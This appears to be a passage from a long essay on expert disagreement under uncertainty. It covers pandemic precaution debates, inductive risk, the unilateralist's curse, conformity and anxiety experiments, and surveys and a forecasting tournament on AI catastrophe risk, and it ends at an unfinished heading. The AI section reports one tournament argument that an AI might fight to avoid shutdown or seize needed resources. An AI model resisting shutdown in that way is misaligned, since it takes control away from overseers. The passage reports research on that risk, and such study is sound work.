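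They also had a mathematical reason to worry about uncertainty. Suppose 100 people are infected, and two equally reliable epidemiologists disagree about whether the number will multiply by 1.5 or by 2.5 each week. After ten weeks there would be about 5,800 cases on the lower estimate and about 950,000 on the higher. If each estimate is equally likely to be right, the expected number is about 480,000. Someone who averaged the two growth rates and multiplied by 2 each week would predict only about 102,000, and so would miss most of the expected cases.

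Their most controversial argument was that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb had found that deaths in past pandemics have such a "fat-tailed" distribution that their average is useless as a guide. Most pandemics kill relatively few people, but a single new one can kill more than all the earlier ones combined, so the average doesn't stabilize as more pandemics are counted. In the distribution that best fits the largest pandemics, the theoretical average is infinite. Taleb and colleagues compared using cost-benefit analysis for pandemics to using it for Russian roulette, where a player who loses can't play again. For such risks, they thought anyone who wanted to wait should have to show that waiting was harmless.

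Taleb and colleagues limited this argument to dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system. Ioannidis had compared the risk of dying from the virus for people under 65 with the risk of dying in a car on the way to work. They objected that car accidents aren't contagious. A thousand extra deaths from the virus in one city would be a sign of many more to come, but a thousand road deaths wouldn't.

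That is a good reason not to judge an epidemic by the risk to one person, but it is less clearly a reason not to weigh harms against benefits. The number of deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so the expected loss is finite, even if nobody can estimate it well. And if a risk of ruin overrides every other harm, that must include a risk of ruin from the precaution itself. Ioannidis thought that lockdowns might do catastrophic damage, so the principle doesn't show which danger to put first.

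Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed the poor record of epidemic forecasts on causes including bad data, wrong assumptions and groupthink. They argued that anyone who considers extreme outcomes of the disease should also consider extreme outcomes of the measures against it. Taleb had said that people don't wait for an accident before they put on a seat belt, or for a fire before they buy insurance. Ioannidis answered that seat belts cost almost nothing, but a long lockdown might be like paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth.

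The two sides disagreed less about milder precautions. Taleb and colleagues recommended face masks, quarantines for travellers from distant places and limits on gatherings where one person can infect many. Ioannidis thought that seat belts were a better comparison for masks and hand washing than for lockdowns. Taleb and his co-authors acknowledged that lockdowns could do lasting damage, and defended them only as a temporary measure, needed because governments had neglected the milder ones. Masks resemble the $3 million precaution for the dam above the town, which both engineers would accept. A long lockdown is more like cutting off a city's water, and people who disagreed about the risk could reasonably disagree about whether to impose one.

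The pandemic was much worse than Ioannidis calculated. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, and reports that more than a million people died of COVID-19 in the United States. If only 1% of Americans had caught the virus, as he assumed, it would have had to kill about 30% of those infected to cause a million deaths. So his assumption about how far it would spread must have been badly wrong, which supports Taleb's warning about things that multiply. But the number of deaths doesn't show that every lockdown was worthwhile, because that also depends on how many deaths each one prevented and what other harm it did.

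Cocchiaro and Trpin cite an argument that the evidence in this dispute allowed more than one reasonable conclusion. In March 2020, much more evidence was on its way, but governments couldn't simply wait for it. Taleb and his co-authors pointed out that slowing the disease would itself allow time to learn how to treat it, so governments could act early and still collect the data that Ioannidis wanted.

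### How much evidence is enough

Ioannidis and Taleb also disagreed about how strong the evidence has to be before scientists call for action. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't answer such questions without making ethical judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the evidence must be stronger when a mistake would be worse. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but we can accept more doubt about whether a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

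Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." One of Rudner's examples was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction its scientists had required before their first explosion, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. He also pointed out that the levels at which statisticians customarily test hypotheses, such as 5%, have no rigorous theoretical basis. Using the 5% level means accepting a certain risk of error, and whether that risk is reasonable depends on the consequences of the error.

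An obvious reply is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known defence of this view in 1956. It fits the dam well, since a farmer and a town council can use the same estimate even though they have different amounts to lose.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, so she must still decide whether she has enough evidence for it. This answer doesn't work as it stands, because the worried engineer can have a credence of 20% without first accepting a hypothesis about what her credence should be. But she still has to decide when to stop checking and hand in her report, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be.

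Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by pointing out that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, describe what they observe and interpret the results. For instance, a pathologist who sees a borderline growth in a rat's liver has to record it as a tumour or not, and either could be a mistake. An engineer who finds an odd pressure reading has to decide whether it shows seepage or a faulty gauge. If she fears missing a failure more than raising a false alarm, she may count it as seepage. Her colleague may have the opposite fear, and part of the difference between their probabilities would then come from their values. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas opposes the view that scientists should try to keep values out of such judgements.

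Douglas seems right that some of these choices are unavoidable. But if an expert is cautious at every step and doesn't tell anyone, the people who rely on her may count the same danger twice. Suppose her best estimate of the risk is 1%, but to be safe she makes three borderline choices that each double it, and she reports 8%. In the valley with farms, the owner should lower the water if the risk is above 3%, a threshold that already reflects how bad a failure would be. He lowers the water because of her report, though on her best estimate he should have left it alone.

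Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these scientists have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Suppose an engineer's opinion is no more precise than "somewhere around 5%", and the council's form allows only "low", "medium" or "high". The engineer can hardly choose a box without thinking about what the council will do if she ticks the wrong one.

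The pandemic showed how letting the stakes change one's standards of evidence can go wrong. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* discusses health experts who played down how well masks worked to save them for healthcare workers, and scientists who dismissed the idea that the virus had escaped from a laboratory because they feared it would encourage xenophobia. Both groups plausibly changed how much evidence they required because of what people might do with the conclusion. The paper considers whether society should accept that scientists behave like this and give them less political power, or expect them to keep the same standards whether a claim is convenient or not.

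The second response seems better for questions about risk. The experts could have said that masks probably worked and that hospitals needed them more. People might have bought them anyway, but they would have had less reason to distrust the next announcement. If an engineer has to make a borderline choice, she can tell the council how she made it and what her estimate would have been had she chosen differently.

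### When anyone can act alone

The dam has one owner, who can listen to everybody and then decide. In other cases, several people can each act without the others' permission. Suppose five laboratories have independently discovered how to make a virus more contagious. Each could publish the method, which might help people develop vaccines but might also help someone build a weapon. Suppose also that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has an independent 20% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%.

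In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone wants what is best for the public and is equally good at judging it, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea.

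The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, before publishing, each of the five scientists can ask how good publication is likely to be if she is the only one who favours it.

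In one of the models that Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone's estimate of an action's value contains an error that is typically as large as the real differences in value between actions. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If four people can, each should act only if her estimate is at least as large as the standard deviation of the errors. Few people can do this calculation in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people leave the decision to the group and "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, a scientist who thinks publication would be safe can keep that view but not publish if the group is against it.

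How much this helps depends on how the group decides. The table gives the chances of both kinds of mistake for a group of five people. Each person has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, both when publication would be harmful and when it would be useful.

| Who can decide to publish | Chance that they publish something harmful | Chance that they fail to publish something useful |
|---|---|---|
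| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| One person chosen in advance | 20% | 20% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% |
| All five together | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote does well in both columns. But if publishing something harmful could kill millions of people, and failing to publish something useful would only delay a vaccine slightly, the group should probably require everyone to agree. In other cases, high stakes are a reason to let any one member act. Suppose five engineers watch the dam. A needless evacuation would lose the town a day's work, while a missed failure would drown people, so any one of the engineers should be able to order an evacuation, just as anyone in a building can set off the fire alarm. Whether high stakes are a reason to defer to the group depends on which mistake would be worse.

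These figures also assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed study and were always right or wrong together, the chance that someone published something harmful would be only 20%, but a majority vote wouldn't reduce it. Having someone check the study would help more than voting.

It can also be hard to say who belongs to the group. A vote among those who could publish leaves out scientists who thought the research too dangerous to begin, so it may favour publication. It also leaves out the public, who would suffer most if the virus escaped. Scientists have sometimes organised wider discussions. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended the following February, when they met at Asilomar in California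 and agreed on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their peers. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably thought that nobody should leak it, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, uses this concession about history to argue against the principle of conformity.

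The three philosophers answer that people may remember the rebels who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that Ellsberg might have won the vote if it had included members of the public. They add that most people in the past may have been too deferential, in which case a tendency to act alone partly corrected that mistake. They conclude only that there is a presumption in favour of conforming, which is weaker wherever people are already too reluctant to act.

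Ellsberg's case also differs from the virus case in how much protection secrecy gave. A government that hides its mistakes has a reason to call disclosure dangerous, and the colleagues who might have outvoted him worked for that government. In the dam case, if most of her colleagues vote against lowering the water, the worried engineer shouldn't go out at night and open the gates. But she can still tell the council why she thinks the risk is 20%, because sharing her opinion, unlike publishing a recipe for a virus, leaves the council free to decide.

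## What importance, deadlines and anxiety do to judgement

The worried engineer's estimate can help the council only if she still gives it when a town depends on the answer, the meeting is about to end and everyone else has said 0.1%. High stakes might push her to join the majority, even though they don't oblige her to. Psychologists have tested for this effect by paying people for correct answers, hurrying them and frightening them.

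### Paying people to be right

Much of this research builds on experiments that Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch sat each participant among six to eight people secretly working for him, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When the others all named the same wrong line, participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. The finding has held up well. A review of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25%, and FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two recent replications, both successful.

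Asch's participants lost nothing by being wrong. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated his experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each sitting with five accomplices. They paid a random half of the participants one Swiss franc for every correct answer. In the six rounds where the accomplices lied, unpaid participants were wrong 33% of the time and paid ones 25%. The payment prevented only about one error in four, though a larger one might have prevented more.

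Because participants answered aloud, their errors don't show what they believed. Someone who can see the right line and names the wrong one has misreported her opinion without changing it. Similarly, an engineer might agree to 0.1% in a meeting and still believe 20%. Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, which have no correct answer to reward. When the accomplices had all said yes, 72% of participants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, against 29% when they had all said no. Some of those people may have changed their minds, while others were probably avoiding an argument with strangers.

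The effect of a reward may depend on how hard the question is. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, used eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, and had two accomplices agree on a wrong answer. The first study, as Franzen and Mader describe it, had 90 participants, some of whom could win $20 by scoring in the top 12%. On the easy version, the prize cut the error rate by about half, to 15%. On the hard version, people who could win the prize followed the accomplices more often than people who couldn't. Baron and colleagues found the same increase on hard tasks in a second study.

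It may be reasonable to defer more when a hard question matters. Suppose each witness has a 40% chance of picking the right face out of four, and a 20% chance of picking each wrong one. If two witnesses independently choose one face and a third chooses another, the pair's choice has a 50% chance of being right and the third witness's has a 25% chance. A prize for accuracy therefore gives her a good reason to go along with them. On an easy task, she may be able to see that they are wrong, as a diner can see that his share of the bill isn't $450.

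The accomplices had agreed to lie, so everyone who trusted them did worse. An experiment like this can show that a reward makes people defer, but not whether they would be wrong to defer to honest colleagues. The result is still worrying for the dam, because the engineers' question is hard, and a serious danger may make them more willing to follow each other when they are least able to check who is right.

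Other studies of rewards have had mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe an online experiment in which 391 people answered trivia questions with the most popular answer on display. The more money a correct answer earned, the more often people gave the popular one. In another experiment, rewards made people conform less when they predicted share prices. In a third, individual rewards eliminated conformity, but only ten people were in that condition and some may have noticed the trick. Franzen and Mader think their own result casts doubt on the claim that rewards increase conformity. However, their participants compared lines, which is probably closer to the easy eyewitness task than to the hard one, so their result and Baron's are compatible.

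A reward can also help individuals at the group's expense. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi and colleagues (2019) found that people moved more towards others' estimates when they were rewarded individually than when they were rewarded as a group. Their estimates became more alike, and the group's combined estimate became less accurate. If every engineer on a panel will be blamed personally for a bad forecast, each has a reason to copy the others, and the panel may end up with nearly identical forecasts.

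Money can also reward agreement itself, as when a consultant knows that a client will drop her if she contradicts the other consultants. Greenberg and Liljeholm (2021), in *Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice*, studied the cost of agreeing in a gambling task with hypothetical money. The expertise of a dissenting minority influenced participants when following an inexpert majority cost nothing, but made no significant difference when following the majority came at a cost. Interpreting an experiment on stakes therefore requires knowing which answer the stakes favoured as well as how large they were.

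### Dissent near a deadline

In 1991, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported a study of Israeli scouts who had to agree on where to camp. One member of the group, working for the researchers, held out for a different place. The others rejected this dissenter more strongly when the deadline was near. Unpleasant noise had a similar effect in related experiments. Kruglanski and Webster proposed that both conditions make people want a firm answer, whatever it is, and that a dissenter keeps them from having one.

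A group can reject a dissenter without anyone having been won over to the majority view. The scouts who wanted to camp by the river presumably wanted to before the deadline approached. But a hurried group that punishes dissent may never hear the dissenter's evidence, and the next person with doubts may keep quiet. This is another reason for an emergency panel to collect written estimates before anyone speaks, because people are less likely to resent a dissenter whose figure is already written down beside their own.

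Choosing a campsite is also partly a matter of taste. Engineers who have to agree on a probability might be more patient with a difficult colleague, or less patient if they think her objections put the town at risk.

### Whether anxious people take more advice

Fear seems to encourage conformity too. John Darley reported in 1966 that people conformed more when they expected an electric shock. The largest set of experiments on anxiety and advice is more recent, but there are serious doubts about its data.

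*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments, which also appear in Brooks's doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013). In the first, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs, then watched either a film clip of a climbing accident or a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, 90% of the anxious students and 72% of the others asked to see another person's estimates. Among those who saw the estimates, the anxious students moved their guesses 55% of the way towards them, and the others 39%.

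Anxiety might have improved how the students used advice. People usually move only about a third of the way towards advice, though giving it the weight an equal deserves would mean moving half. Anxiety apparently brought the students close to half, and the estimates in this experiment were within 5% of the truth.

The trouble came when the advice was worse. In two of the later experiments, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar after writing about either an anxious experience or an ordinary evening. In one, 118 students learned how often their adviser had been accurate before. In the other, 139 students learned whether their adviser would earn more if the students guessed too high. The figures show how far the students moved towards the advice.

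| What they knew about the adviser | Neutral participants | Anxious participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 34% | 56–60% |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 11% | 56–60% |
| Paid for the participant's accuracy | 34% | 58% |
| Paid more if the participant guessed too high | 15% | 61% |

The neutral participants gave much less weight to an inaccurate or biased adviser, while the anxious ones gave all four advisers about the same weight. The difference between the two groups' reactions to biased advisers fell just short of statistical significance when Brooks analysed everyone together. Signs of quality ordinarily matter a great deal, and Bailey and colleagues found that they were the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. If anxiety stops people from noticing these signs, a frightened council could give a salesman's advice as much weight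 as an engineer's.

In an experiment with 127 students, Gino and colleagues also compared anxiety with anger. Anxious students took more advice than neutral ones, and angry students took less. Both emotions are unpleasant, so unpleasantness can't explain the difference. Gino and colleagues favour an explanation based on self-confidence, which was lowest in the anxious group and highest in the angry one. Gino and Schweitzer (2008) had earlier found, in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, that anger made people less receptive to advice and gratitude made them more receptive. In those experiments, the more receptive people were more accurate.

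It is hard to know how much of this to believe. Data Colada, a blog by three researchers, has presented evidence of data tampering in four papers that Francesca Gino co-authored, all now retracted. Gino sued the three researchers and Harvard, her employer. The anxiety paper isn't one of the four, but a project called Many Co-Authors asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors about the data behind their joint work. According to its page on the anxiety paper, neither Alison Wood Brooks nor Maurice Schweitzer has the data to reproduce any of the paper's eight experiments. Both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of them, and that they never had the raw data for those five.

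Nobody has vetted these answers, and Gino chose not to take part. In Francesca v Harvard's *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, she objects that the project lets other people blame her for their own flawed studies. Missing data doesn't show that a result is false, but the dissertation also contains a small sign of carelessness. It describes the anxious participants in the third experiment as less confident, while the averages printed beside that claim give them the higher score, 3.62 against 3.00. The two numbers may just be in the wrong order, but readers can't check them against the data.

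An independent experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Social learning under acute stress*, Cingl (2018) put some of his 140 participants under stress, which he confirmed by measuring their cortisol, heart rate and mood. All the participants had to update their estimates after private evidence and after observing other people. Cingl expected stressed people to rely more on others, but he found no effect on the weight they gave to others or on how precisely they updated. Stress isn't quite the same as anxiety about one's own competence, and a study of this size could miss a small effect, but it should have had a good chance of finding one as large as Gino and colleagues reported.

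The experiments are better evidence that pressure can change how readily people agree than that it makes them more accurate. Paying people made them more accurate at comparing lines but less accurate at a hard face-identification task, and it made groups less accurate in Bazazi's experiment. So an engineer who learns that five frightened colleagues have changed their estimates to 0.1% should ask why. Their agreement is good evidence if a new core sample changed their minds, but it adds little to what she already knew if the approaching deadline did.

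### When fear carries information

Almost all of these experiments used what psychologists call incidental emotion, which carries over from something unrelated to the question. For example, a film about a climbing accident has no bearing on how much a stranger weighs. Directed emotion comes from the matter itself, as when a damp patch on the dam frightens the engineer. The experiments with film clips don't show that she should ignore that fear.

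Suppose two doctors examine a lung scan with a small shadow on it. One puts the chance of cancer at 30%, the other at 3%. The first doctor lost a patient last month and feels uneasy about this scan. Her colleague thinks she is still upset. On Freedman's theory, her distress might mean she needs more evidence before she believes anything outright about the scan, but neither doctor can use that to work out whether 30% is too high.

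Suppose a doctor is judging a shadow on a lung scan while still uneasy about a patient who died. If he died after a car crash, his death is not evidence about lung shadows, and her unease has no bearing on the scan. If he died of a cancer that she had seen on a scan and judged harmless, his death is evidence, but only weak evidence. Suppose 6 of the 200 such shadows she had seen before turned out to be cancer, a rate of 3%. The new case makes it 7 in 201, or about 3.5%. If the death alone has raised her estimate from 3% to 30%, she is responding mostly to how vividly she remembers it.

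In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that reading about one person's death led people to give higher estimates of how often other people die, even from unrelated causes. The readers had learned almost nothing about those causes, but they felt worse, and other risks seemed greater to them.

But her unease may come from the scan. Experienced doctors notice things they can't immediately describe, such as an edge that is slightly too ragged, and alarm may be the first sign that she has noticed something. There is some evidence that such feelings can be useful. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues studied sick children in Belgium in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012). Doctors had examined 3,369 of the children and judged that their illness wasn't severe, but six later went to hospital with a serious infection.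 The doctors had felt that something was wrong in two of those six cases, and in 44 of the others. So when a doctor had that feeling, the chance of a serious infection was about 4%, compared with about 0.2% for the whole group. The difference is large, though it rests on only two cases. The feeling also tended to go with signs a doctor could have named, such as drowsiness or a parent's worry that this illness was unlike earlier ones.

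The uneasy doctor could look at her own record in the same way. Suppose she felt this kind of alarm at 4 of the 6 cancers and at 20 of the 194 harmless shadows. Then 4 of the 24 shadows that alarmed her were cancer, or about 17%, far above the usual 3%, though the figure is rough because there were only six cancers. Her colleague should take her alarm seriously too, although he feels none himself, and he can do so without sharing her reading of the scan. The independence principle allows both of them to use her record.

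The record may be out of date, though. If she has become jumpy since the death, she might now feel alarm at 5 out of 6 cancers and 95 of 194 harmless shadows. Only 5% of the shadows that alarmed her would then be cancer, so her alarm would hardly change the odds. It might still feel the same to her as it did last year, when it was much better evidence.

Fear can also mislead her because it responds to how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. If the thought of missing a cancer makes her feel that cancer is more probable, and she then also recommends a biopsy because missing one would be terrible, she has counted the same harm twice. She could check for this by imagining that the scan came from a set of old training images and nobody's life depended on her answer. If the shadow no longer bothers her, she was probably reacting to the stakes. If it still looks wrong, she should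 try to work out why.

It would be unfair to examine only her feelings, because her colleague's calm is also a feeling. He may be calm because he has read thousands of these scans accurately, or because he has never seen one of his mistakes kill somebody. In the second case, his lack of that experience may have influenced his 3% estimate as much as her experience influenced her 30%.

### Felt self-trust

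Barker claims that felt self-trust can make it rational to stand firm in a disagreement. On this kind of view, if the doctor looks at the scan again and feels that she can rely on what she sees, that feeling may entitle her to stay at 30% even though an equally able colleague disagrees.

This has some appeal, because nobody could reach a diagnosis without some self-trust. A doctor who had none would recheck every scan forever, since she would trust her second look no more than her first. A patient's death can also damage a good doctor's self-trust without making her worse at reading scans. If she then defers to everyone for six months, her patients lose the benefit of her judgement. It might well be rational for her to recover some confidence and disagree more often.

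However, her skill seems to be what makes it rational to hold on to 30%. Her record shows that she reads scans as well as she did before, so her confidence ought to return to what it was. If her record had always been poor, feeling reliable would give her no reason to hold on to 30%. Her colleague may feel just as sure of himself, and then their feelings can make it rational for both to stand firm only if it is rational for both to ignore a peer.

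Moods are also a problem for the claim. Ordinary experience suggests that a bad night or a quarrel can change how much people trust themselves, even if the figures from the anxiety experiments are unsound. Suppose the doctor feels sure of herself on Monday but unsure on Tuesday because of an argument at home. If felt self-trust were enough, she should stay at 30% on Monday and move towards 3% on Tuesday, even though the scan, her colleague and her skill are the same on both days.

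Her feeling of self-trust can still be useful evidence if it is usually stronger when she is right. She could check this by noting how sure she feels about each scan and comparing her notes with the biopsy results.

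## What AI experts disagree about, and what happened when they argued it out

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a global catastrophe the way the doctor can check her confidence against biopsy results. No such catastrophe has happened, and forecasters will probably never have a series of cases to score themselves on.

People who worry about such a catastrophe mainly fear two things. Someone could use AI to kill on a huge scale, for example by designing a virus, or people could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than humans and pursue goals nobody intended. Specialists' views of these dangers differ about as widely as the two engineers' views of the dam. Some specialists have spent weeks trying to resolve their disagreement while researchers recorded their estimates.

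### What researchers say in surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About a tenth replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from the previous round, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

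The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers say 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%, their median is 10% and their mean is about 18%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of only 5% in the 2023 round, so the median had since doubled to 10%. The mean rose less sharply, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more choose the higher figure. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the latest respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there.

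The 10% response rate could also have biased the results. If the people who didn't reply would have said 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%. They could equally have been more worried than the people who replied. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. AI Impacts thinks it probably heard too little from researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less.

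The average answer can depend heavily on who chooses to respond. People who had chosen to spend an evening at a public event on AI risk at Harvard were asked a similar question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on political and economic questions with answers a few months or years away. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive over a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put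 it at 2.4%, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who may not have reached their answers independently. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

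| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts on FRI's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters on FRI's panel | May–June 2026 | The same | Median 2.4% |
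| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | 2026 | Extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%, with some giving no estimate |

In a still more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 but didn't ask them for probabilities. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These answers are compatible, since someone can think a technology will probably turn out well and still see a serious chance of disaster.

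### Why the figures can't be compared directly

The three questions have different deadlines and count different outcomes, so the table doesn't show that published researchers are twice as worried as FRI's experts. If AI systems permanently took all important decisions out of human hands without killing anyone, AI Impacts and Svenska Dagbladet would count that, but FRI wouldn't. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and civilisation then recovered, only FRI would count it. One person could consistently answer 10% to the first question, 5% to the second and 3% to the third.

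Changing the threshold can even reverse which group looks more worried. FRI also asked its panel about an event before the end of 2050 in which AI killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. So superforecasters are more doubtful than experts about the very worst outcomes, but they don't generally think AI is safer.

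Experts' forecasts can depend on how a question is worded, even when two versions seem to ask for the same thing. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. But the researchers gave even odds of the first happening by 2042 and the second by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the previous round. If a change in wording can move a forecast by half a century, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of risk means very little.

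Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their main concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name misinformation first, because she sees it every day.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement among FRI's experts with the uncertainty each expert expressed about her own forecasts. Across all the panel's questions about AI, disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. A typical expert was therefore about as unsure of her own answer as the experts were divided among themselves. They did not split neatly into camps that were each sure of their answer.

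### The 2022 tournament

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts. They worked in four stages and refined their forecasts and reasons in teams. They could win prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

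The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, which is a different skill. Hadshar, who published the tournament's AI results with FRI, reports that the best predictors in both groups were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

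The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. In team discussions, less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might fight to avoid being shut down or use up resources that people need to live, and that it might need to succeed only once. Neither group persuaded the other much.

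Some of the gap came from disagreement about timing. After the tournament, participants answered further questions. For one of these, they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as much as that would.

| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
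|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 to 1 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 to 1 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | just over 2 to 1 |

Much of the relative gap disappeared once everyone assumed the same arrival date and forecast a century further ahead. The comparison is rough, because fewer than 25 AI experts answered and the later questions used a slightly different definition of extinction. But it suggests that some superforecasters gave low figures because they expected events to unfold slowly.

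The two groups also had similar priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI.

FRI's 2026 panel answered a question very similar to one from the tournament, about the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group and year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
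|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

By 2026, the experts' figure for 2100 was about twice the superforecasters', down from almost six times. The experts' lower figures may reflect whom FRI asked rather than slow persuasion, because only 30 AI experts answered in 2022 and the later panel wasn't the same group. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is more striking, because it was ten times as high in 2026 as in 2022, even though half of the period had passed without a catastrophe.

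### Eleven against eleven

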